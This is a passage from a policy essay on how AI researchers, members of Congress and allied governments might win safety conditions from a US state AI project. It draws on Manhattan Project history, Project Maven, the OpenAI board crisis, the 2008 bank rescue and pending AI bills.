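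Condon's case shows that an early demand can fail, and the Los Alamos case shows that people can have leverage late in a project and not use it. The size of the demand probably explains more of the difference between 1943 and 1945 than timing does. If the Chicago scientists had asked for a demonstration in 1943 and threatened to stop work, Groves would have had to negotiate, but it's hard to imagine him promising never to surprise an enemy with the bomb. Timing still mattered, because by 1945 the scientists could no longer force him to negotiate.

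This is a reason for AI researchers to ask early for conditions that officials can accept. A rule letting safety staff report directly to an outside inspector resembles the 1943 demand, while a right to veto the wartime use of a finished system looks much more like Szilard's.

### What one departure achieved

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. Near the end of 1944, he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

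Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to give atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Rotblat could show that much of it was invented, and the chief admitted it was worthless. But the chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore could not learn from his example, and there was no public to pressure Groves. The United States kept Rotblat out until 1964 because of a spying accusation.

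Rotblat also asked why others had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He judged that most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. If he was right, his resignation alone would have had little chance of starting a wider refusal, even if he had been allowed to explain it.

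An AI researcher who resigns today can at least explain why in public. A state project could prevent even that by classifying the reasons for the resignation. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested. Other specialists then voiced similar fears, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*, a Turkish news report. The same report describes a letter in which three Democratic members of the House urged the Speaker to cancel a recess until Congress had acted on AI. Coxon may have contributed to the alarm behind that letter, though concern had been growing for weeks.

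### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Defense Department began Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google took a contract to help. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees, later about 4,000, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned. The signers made up less than 5 per cent of the parent company's workforce, but Google was competing hard for AI specialists and did not want a reputation that put them off.

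On 1 June, within two months of the protest, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The staff therefore got the cancellation they wanted, but with a delay, and a weaker policy than they had asked for.

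The Defense Department carried on with Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work, and in 2024 the army gave it a contract worth up to $480 million for a system descended from the project. Google's employees had leverage over Google because it needed them, but they had very little over the department, which only needed someone who could do the job.

Google has since reversed the policy too. In February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making them, and in April 2026 it accepted the classified agreement that allows any lawful government purpose. By then its staff also knew that protesting had become riskier. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel.

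Under a single state project, officials could not respond to a walkout by hiring a rival American laboratory, because they would have absorbed the rivals. But researchers who walked out would have nowhere else to do frontier research.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The threat by OpenAI's staff to resign shows how much an alternative employer matters. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By 20 November more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might resign and join Microsoft unless the whole board stepped down and Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, returned.

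The employees' organised refusal had almost everything that makes such a threat believable. Nine in ten employees had signed, and they could see each other's names. Microsoft had promised everyone a job, and had the computing power and the rights to OpenAI's technology that they would need to continue their work. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman.

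The board gave way late on 21 November. Altman and Brockman returned, and of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed. The staff got most of what they wanted in under five days, although the board undoubtedly had the legal right to refuse. Altman's reinstatement has lasted. He conceded his board seat when he returned, but regained it in March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed his dismissal.

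The result did not strengthen outside control of the company. Two of the departing directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had taken a close interest in AI risk, and the staff had just shown that OpenAI's board could not remove its chief executive against their wishes. Researchers with leverage may use it for their leader, their shares or their own working conditions. Groves would also have been much harder to pressure than a four-person board whose staff could all leave overnight, because he controlled the other laboratories where his scientists might have gone.

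### "Pacing the Frontier"

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. The number of signers soon rose to 1,293, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

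They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make systems improve faster than people could understand or control them. Competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately set the pace of frontier AI development.

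The signers of the open letter wanted governments to have the means to slow AI development later, and took no position on whether to do so now, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an essay supporting the letter. Hadas Gold of CNN overstated the request when she described it as a call to slow development. Mowshowitz thinks so many people could sign because the request was modest. Szilard also softened his first petition to attract more signatures, but gained only about ten more in Chicago.

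The employers largely supported the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had also discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. This makes it hard to read the letter as pressure from staff on their managers. Nobody threatened to stop work, so ignoring the request carried no stated consequence.

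The results by December 2026 are mixed. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). The channel could become part of what the signers asked for, though there is no evidence that they caused the agreement. Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the White House Accord contains no mechanism for slowing development. The government has not yet promised the signers anything, so it has not reversed any concession to them.

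If more than a thousand people from competing companies later wanted to make their work for a state project conditional on inspections, they would at least know from the letter whom to call. They would still have to agree on a condition and on what to do if officials refused it.

### Clearances, contracts and visas

A government can weaken researchers' threat to leave before anyone makes it, probably best through security clearances. Anyone who accepts a clearance takes on a lifelong duty not to disclose classified information, so a researcher who resigns over a dangerous training run may be unable to explain the danger publicly. Losing the clearance also rules out other classified work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance.

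Few signers of Szilard's petition were able to continue in the weapons industry, and many could not get the necessary clearance, according to the museum's account of his campaign. Government files contain undated lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with the signers' job titles, thinks officials used the lists for retaliation. At least two signers could not have resigned, because they belonged to an army unit of technically trained soldiers.

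Clearances can also give the people who have them more bargaining power. The government rarely grants them to foreign citizens, who make up a large share of AI researchers. If a project can hire only researchers who qualify, each one is harder to replace.

Private secrecy agreements have similar effects. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies themselves. The Hill reported that six of them signed anonymously. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* adds that they wanted protection from retaliation. OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it or risk losing vested equity, but it dropped the practice in May 2024 after journalists exposed it.

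Non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave, matter less in the United States than elsewhere. California, where most of the leading developers are based, does not enforce them against ordinary employees. Researchers can therefore move easily between companies, which gives them much of their leverage. A project that absorbed the main developers would not need such clauses, because researchers would have no competitor to join.

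Researchers who depend on visas are the most vulnerable to pressure. A researcher on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled foreign workers, generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If she is in a dispute with the government, that same government decides whether she can stay. But officials have some reason for restraint, because a government in a race may fear driving away talented people more than it dislikes their demands. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen on suspicion of communism. It kept him in the country for five years before letting him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

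### If AI can do the research

All of this assumes a project needs many researchers, but the companies' own measurements suggest it may soon need fewer. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure gives little information about who decided what to build.

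Anthropic tried to measure this more directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, compared with under 1 per cent in February. The category covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, so it does not mean that a quarter of the research would continue without the staff. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and no outsider has confirmed them.

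OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

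AI agents did less well in an independent test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and newer models have appeared since, but the results suggest that judging what is worth trying and whether a result is right was harder to automate than writing the code.

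If AI can do some of the staff's work, their remaining leverage depends on how the parts of that work fit together. In the earlier example, the project is worth 100 with their cooperation and 60 without it, so a walkout would reduce its value by 40, and the staff acting together could obtain 20. If each part adds value independently, automating a share of the work reduces the loss from a walkout by the same share. If every part is necessary, a walkout does as much damage as before until AI can do all of them.

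| Share of staff work that AI can do alone | Concession if the parts add up | Concession if every part is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 26% | 14.8 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 2 | 20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The 26 per cent row uses Anthropic's figure and overstates the effect, because humans still supervise that work. Real research presumably falls between the two columns. A project can continue for a while without new ideas, but it needs someone to notice when a training run has gone wrong.

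As automation advances, leverage should pass from the research staff as a whole to the few people who choose the experiments and check the results. A small group can organise more easily than a thousand people. But officials can also satisfy its members one at a time with money or rank, or look for a handful of replacements who don't share their concerns about safety. (A careful researcher who quits may make that easier by giving up her place.)

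Researchers might lose their leverage before a government project begins if AI systems can do their work by then. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. OpenAI and Anthropic both gain from the expectation of rapid progress, and a company's target is weak evidence of when it will succeed. But a government that moves gradually could easily take until 2028 to combine the developers' work into one project.

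Los Alamos had to recruit physicists before it could begin its research. A project that started after AI could do the research would need model weights, computing power and perhaps a few supervisors, and it could proceed even if every other researcher refused to join. The company that held the weights could still bargain until it handed them over. Researchers who want conditions of their own would have to secure them while their employers and the government still need their work, which may mean asking before anyone has announced a project.

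## What votes in Congress can obtain

If a president needs a new law, legislators can ask for safety conditions before they pass it. AI can't replace their votes, though it may eventually replace most of a project's researchers. How much legislators get depends on how many votes the law needs and on what the president can still do if the bill fails.

### When a vote is pivotal

A single vote in Congress usually doesn't change the outcome. The Senate passed September's stopgap spending law almost unanimously, for example, so no one senator could have stopped it. A vote is pivotal if the measure would fail without it, and the rules of each house determine which members' votes are pivotal.

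In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel ranks legislators from the one who most wants a bill to the one who least wants it. A bill needs a simple majority to pass, so its supporters usually need the vote of the 51st senator in the ranking. But senators can prolong debate on most bills, and ending it takes 60 votes, so supporters must also win over the 60th senator. If the president vetoes the bill, they need two thirds of each house, which means the 67th senator and the 290th member of the House when everyone votes. Krehbiel used the model to explain why Congress often leaves a law alone even when most of its members want to change it.

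From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If they all back a bill to restrain a state project, they need four Republican senators to end debate. To override a veto, they need 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans. A president who wants a bill to expand the project needs 16 Democratic senators to end debate and about 45 Democrats for a majority in the House, even if every Republican supports it.

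He would look for the 16 senators who ask for the least. He might not need the votes of the senators who care most about AI risk, and could then ignore them.

In the autumn of 2025, Senate Democrats refused for almost six weeks to fund the government unless Congress extended subsidies for health insurance. On 9 November, eight members of their caucus voted with the Republicans, who then had exactly the 60 votes they needed, so each of the eight votes was decisive. In return, the eight obtained the reinstatement of dismissed federal workers and a promise of a later vote on the subsidies. The Senate held that vote in December, and the extension failed.

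Krehbiel's model leaves out party leaders, who can get larger concessions in exchange for votes because they decide which bills reach the floor. If Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, won't schedule a bill, 45 Democrats who support it can pass it only by joining the Republicans in a petition that forces a vote. Leaders can therefore demand a condition on behalf of the whole party, as long as their members don't make separate deals.

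### What a legislator has to trade

A pivotal legislator has leverage only if the project needs Congress to act. If officials can run the project with the money and powers they already have, it continues when Congress does nothing, and legislators who want safety conditions have to impose them over a veto. If the project stops unless Congress passes a law, the same legislators only have to withhold their votes.

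| Situation | Senators needed | House members needed | Must both houses agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project needs a new law, and legislators refuse to pass it without conditions | 41 | 218 | No, either house can block it |
| The project needs no new law, and legislators impose conditions over a veto | 67 | 290 | Yes |

The project might need Congress to provide new money, grant new legal authority, confirm senior officials, or renew an expiring law. If it needs none of these, a swing legislator has no vote to trade for safety conditions.

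Confirmations are probably the easiest of the four to avoid. A president can appoint an acting official for a limited time, or give the work to someone who already has another post, as Trump did when he put the director of national intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Renewals are harder to avoid, and they recur. The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 would therefore deprive legislators of several chances to bargain, and they could reasonably ask for something in return.

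Congress has a great deal of leverage over a project that depends on appropriations. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure for fiscal year 2027. Suppose a project built on that infrastructure is worth 100 to the government with the money. Without the money it is still worth 20, because officials could redirect some existing funds. If the two sides split the gain of 80 evenly, as in the earlier examples, legislators who can block the money can obtain conditions worth 40.

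The administration asked for the $46 billion through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority, so Republicans could have approved it without Democratic votes while they controlled both houses. Senate appropriators have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the wider reconciliation request into the ordinary defence spending bill, including money for missile defence, drones and munitions. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) points out that the ordinary bill needs some Democratic support in the Senate. After 3 January, reconciliation will need Democratic votes too.

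Now suppose the companies keep buying chips and paying staff out of their own revenue, while officials direct the work through contracts and a golden share. The project might be worth 90 without any new law and 100 with one, perhaps because a statute would protect it from lawsuits. Legislators could then obtain conditions worth only 5.

Budget law complicates this arrangement. The Antideficiency Act prohibits agencies from spending money that Congress has not appropriated, and another statute requires them to deposit most of the money they receive in the Treasury. Officials therefore can't just collect the companies' money and run the project themselves, but they can have the companies pay the project's expenses directly.

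Even if companies funded the project, the officials supervising or using it would still need salaries and offices, and Congress can attach conditions to the money that pays for those. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, a clause in NASA's annual funding, has barred the agency from spending its money on bilateral cooperation with China without special clearance. A similar clause could bar officials from supervising or using a company-funded project unless outside inspectors had access to it. Legislators would have to put the clause in a bill that the president badly wanted to sign.

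### Bills that could carry conditions in 2027

The annual defence authorisation bill, which sets defence policy, is an obvious candidate. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. By mid-October the full House had passed its version for fiscal year 2027, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In mid-November the two houses still had to agree on a final text. A bill for fiscal year 2028 will follow in 2027 whatever happens to this one.

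Legislators are already trying to attach AI provisions to the defence bill. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and the board reinstated him after Trump intervened. Lau and colleagues report that this added momentum to a bipartisan attempt to include limits on chip exports in the bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The ban would reduce the administration's discretion, so it comes closer to limiting the government than most AI bills do. Jeffries and the outgoing Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, have both supported adding chip restrictions.

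The other large bill funds defence. Government funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and Legal 500 warned of a growing risk that the Pentagon would have to run on stopgap funding for the whole year. Stopgaps usually bar new programmes, so a new AI project would then probably need special permission from Congress, and legislators could attach a condition to that permission. Congress will also have to provide money for fiscal year 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027.

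The Defense Production Act expires on 11 December as well. If Congress again extends it for a few months, the new majorities will vote on the next renewal. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by 3 January, when the outgoing Congress ends.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, suggests using must-pass bills to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he argues that presidents find these bills hard to veto because a veto can shut down the government or leave the military without a budget. Trump has been less easily deterred than this suggests. He vetoed the defence authorisation bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. He has also presided over the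 two longest shutdowns on record. A shutdown hurts voters both parties need, so legislators can credibly hold out for a condition only if they think the public will blame the president.

### The financial rescue of 2008

In September 2008 the government needed a very large sum from Congress within days, so legislators were able to attach conditions. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG under powers it already had, so Congress had no say in the terms. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had no comparable power to buy bad mortgage assets from the banks, so he had to ask Congress for it.

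On 20 September he sent Congress a three-page proposal that would have let him spend up to $700 billion on these assets and barred any court or agency from reviewing his decisions. Over the next eight days congressional leaders turned it into a bill of about 110 pages. The bill released $250 billion at once and another $100 billion if the president certified that it was needed. The remaining $350 billion would follow unless Congress passed a resolution of disapproval. The bill also restored court review and created a special inspector general and a five-member oversight panel chosen by congressional leaders.

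On 29 September the House rejected this bill by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones share index fell 778 points that day. The Senate passed a new version on 1 October by 74 to 25, and the House followed on 3 October by 263 to 171. President George W. Bush signed it within hours, 13 days after Paulson's request.

The failed vote did little for oversight. The bill that the House rejected already included the staged funding, inspector general and panel. Congressional leaders had obtained these before the vote, when Paulson needed them to bring a bill to the floor. The members whose votes became pivotal afterwards mostly settled for other concessions. The second version raised the limit on deposit insurance and added a package of tax breaks, which helped to win over reluctant members, as did the fall in the markets.

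Treasury soon changed how it used the money. On 14 October it announced that it would buy up to $250 billion in bank shares. On 12 November Paulson said he would not buy the mortgage assets at all. The law permitted the change because it let him buy any financial instrument he considered necessary for market stability, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve. On 11 December a bill to lend money to the carmakers failed in the Senate. Eight days later Bush lent General Motors and Chrysler money from the rescue fund.

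The inspector general, Neil Barofsky, started work on 15 December, about seven weeks after the first banks received their money. His office investigated fraud in the programme for more than a decade. The law's oversight bodies therefore outlasted its stated purpose, but they started too late to affect the first big decisions.

Because the money was released in stages, legislators had a second chance to bargain. In January 2009 the incoming Obama administration wanted the last $350 billion and promised in writing to spend at least $50 billion of it on preventing foreclosures. The Senate then voted 52 to 42 against blocking the money. Treasury set aside close to $50 billion for homeowners but was slow to spend it.

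Congress would have had more power if the last stage had required its approval. The money would be released unless Congress disapproved, and the president could veto a disapproval, so opponents needed two thirds of both houses to block it. Under an approval rule, 41 senators could have blocked it. Legislators who fund an AI project in stages could use an approval rule, so that money for the next training run is released only if Congress votes for it after seeing the inspectors' report.

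Congress can't reserve a right to halt the project later by a vote alone. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights or duties only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. Congress can avoid that problem by funding the project in instalments and withholding the next one.

### Civilian control of the atom

Congress faced a more similar question at the end of the Second World War, when it had to decide who should run the atomic programme in peacetime. The army had built the bomb under wartime powers and needed a new law to make the programme permanent.

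Lawyers for the War Department had drafted a bill to control atomic energy by the time Japan surrendered. On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it, and President Truman asked Congress to act quickly. The May–Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission of nine members, with a full-time administrator who could be a serving military officer, and imposed long prison terms for security breaches. May's committee heard witnesses for one day, on 9 October, and prepared to send the bill to the House.

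Many of the project's scientists thought this would make military control permanent. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence at first supported the bill, but younger colleagues at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos organised against it. Szilard and Condon lobbied in Washington. The protests forced May to hold a second day of hearings, and in early November the local groups formed a national federation, now the Federation of American Scientists.

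Senators had meanwhile objected to sending the bill to the Senate's military committee. In late October they created a special committee on atomic energy under Brien McMahon, a new senator from Connecticut, with Condon as its scientific adviser. McMahon introduced a rival bill on 20 December. Truman had lost enthusiasm for May–Johnson by then, and in early February 1946 he publicly endorsed civilian control.

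Two weeks later Canada announced that it had uncovered a Soviet spy ring with access to atomic secrets. In March McMahon's committee voted to give a military board the right to review almost everything the civilian commission did. After a public outcry, the committee limited that right in April to military applications of atomic energy. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote on 1 June, and the House passed an amended version by 265 to 79 on 20 July. Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August, ten months after the army's bill appeared.

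| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | McMahon Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the programme | Nine part-time commissioners and an administrator, who could be an officer | Five full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians |
| Formal role of the military | Officers could hold the top posts | Very small | A liaison committee that could appeal to the president, and an officer in charge of the weapons division |
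| Secrecy | Long prison terms | Open exchange of basic science | Strict control of atomic information, with the death penalty for the worst breaches |

The scientists won their main demand, civilian control. On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the factories, laboratories and bombs from the army. In 1948 Truman refused a military request for custody of the weapons. But the armed forces began to receive them in 1951 and held most of the stockpile by about 1960, although civilians continued to run the weapons laboratories.

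The Act did not limit how many bombs the United States built or what it did with them. The commission's first duty was to produce weapons, and it was also responsible for the safety of its own work. A civilian commission for AI could train dangerous models as fast as a military one, so anyone who wants a safety condition would have to ask for it separately. The Act also stopped most sharing of atomic information with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

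The scientists had no votes, but they benefited from the army's need for a new law. Delay also hurt the army, because researchers were leaving the laboratories and Groves could not promise a future to those who stayed. Projects usually need outsiders less over time, but here the reverse happened. Some of the campaign's success came from influence, since it also persuaded Truman. If the May–Johnson bill had reached the House floor in October, as its sponsors planned, the scientists would have had very little time to use either the army's need for a law or their own influence.

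The choice of committee also mattered, because a military committee would probably have kept most of the War Department's bill. As of 2026, Jeffries has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

### What the current AI bills would require

The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes duties that increase with a developer's revenue and spending. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have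 to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. A company above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed outside verifier with access to its records at any time.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined broadly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding. Penalties for violations could reach $10 million a day. An order could stop a model's training, which Anthropic's contract limits did not cover, as well as its release.

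But the power might not apply to a government project. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" in its definition of catastrophic risk, and it covers only developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". A company under government direction might remain covered because it would still sell its services. A department that trained models for its own classified use could argue that both limits put it outside the Act.

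Even if the bill covered the project, the commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would decide whether to issue an emergency order to stop it. The secretary would also appoint the official who licenses the verifiers, without a Senate confirmation vote. Under the bill, these emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. To turn the bill into a safety condition, legislators would have to name the project as a covered developer, remove the exclusion for federal activity, and give outside inspectors a power that doesn't depend on the secretary.

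A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, could make a government takeover easier. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would fine developers at least $1 million a day if they refused to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Developers would have to hand over model weights, code and training data on request. The department would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Testing by government experts could find serious dangers, but the weights are among the few things a developer can bargain with, and the bill would let officials demand them without accepting any limit on their own conduct.

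The bill's duties fall on any "person" that develops an advanced system. Courts normally presume that this word does not include the federal government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). Legislators who want to bind the project should therefore say so explicitly.

Other proposals differ mainly in who could stop a private developer:

- Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have outlined a bipartisan SAFE AI Act with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that states could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors are still drafting the text.
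- Anthropic's own draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only by asking a federal judge, and would bar other agencies from suspending one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
- OpenAI's June blueprint would require CAISI to test models before release. As Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the tests missed a deadline.
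- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists this among several bills that would ban superintelligence or the methods that might produce it.
- Representative Pramila Jayapal would make AI companies worth $1 billion or more obtain a charter from Congress and seek reapproval every ten years, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains. She has not yet introduced it as a bill.

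Safety campaigners have also concentrated on private developers. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations asked for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies (ARI, 2026). That demand is sensible while companies build the models, but once the government builds them too, the same officials could both set the standards and have to meet them, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

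### What the new majorities can do against a veto

The Democrats' majorities are large but well short of two thirds. Wiblin thinks that an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that rules strict enough to be useful would struggle to get the 67 needed to override a Trump veto. Large majorities seem possible on narrower questions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 9 November 2026 it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy and permitting that includes protections for electricity customers from the costs of data centres. But senators who want to keep local electricity bills down may not want to restrict a national-security project.

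Even without Republican votes, Democrats can refuse to pass the funding and renewals a project needs, and can reject nominees. From January their committees can also issue subpoenas and make officials and company executives testify. Hearings alone don't give legislators leverage, because the government loses nothing by answering questions. But legislators who learn how a project works will know which conditions to ask for, and may later be able to tell whether officials are meeting them.

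Wiblin expects that only another shocking AI incident would change Trump's mind or produce a majority big enough to override him, so he wants supporters to draft good legislation beforehand. Events in 2008 support this advice. A three-page request became law in 13 days, which left little time to think about new conditions. An AI incident could just as easily lead Congress to hastily grant a president wide powers over AI. A short inspection clause that members of both parties had already accepted would be much easier to insert than a new one.

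The president also wants Congress to replace state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He has already ordered the Justice Department to challenge the state laws in court, but only Congress can override them all by statute. Democrats could offer some relief from state rules in exchange for a right to inspect the government's own models.

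Members of Congress would need to be careful about which state laws they gave up in exchange for safety conditions. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so much state law. Khan warns that OpenAI's blueprint could remove state laws before federal testers have methods that work. In November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place. That protects the states but gives the president and the companies less reason to accept safety conditions. A compromise could suspend particular state rules only after inspectors had started work inside the project, and restore them if officials shut the inspectors out.

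## What allied governments can obtain

Congress can refuse the project money and legal powers, and allied countries can refuse it hardware, because they make much of the equipment and many of the chips it would run on. A president can't use the Defense Production Act to give orders to a factory in Taiwan or the Netherlands. An ally that controls something the project needs could therefore ask for a safety condition before supplying it. The closest precedent is Britain's part in the Manhattan Project. Britain began ahead of the United States, fell behind, won a formal veto over the use of the bomb, and later gave up the veto.

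### How Britain lost its lead

In July 1941 a British government committee code-named MAUD concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. American research was less advanced, and the official in charge of it had locked earlier MAUD papers in a safe without showing them to all his colleagues. The final report reached Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, on 3 October, and helped persuade Roosevelt to expand the American programme. On 11 October he wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly.

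Britain's leverage probably peaked that month, but Churchill did not reply until December, and then said only in general terms that he was willing to collaborate. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep secrets. They also feared that the United States would withdraw into isolation after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. The two programmes stayed separate. Britain had already handed over the MAUD report without asking for terms, so it could no longer withhold its most valuable contribution.

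After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the American programme grew quickly. On 30 July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Britain's atomic work, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little to offer in a merger. Bush and Conant had already decided they could manage without British help. In December Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only information it could use during the war. The Americans stopped sharing information on subjects including bomb design and plutonium. Britain retaliated by withholding its scientists, which slowed some American work, and the Americans then ended the exchange altogether.

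British officials considered building an atomic bomb alone. A plant to enrich uranium would cost up to £50 million, and a reactor to make plutonium could take five years. The project would need about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably finish too late to affect the war in Europe. The officials unanimously advised approaching the Americans again first.

| Date | Step | Calendar months since the previous step |
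|---|---|---|
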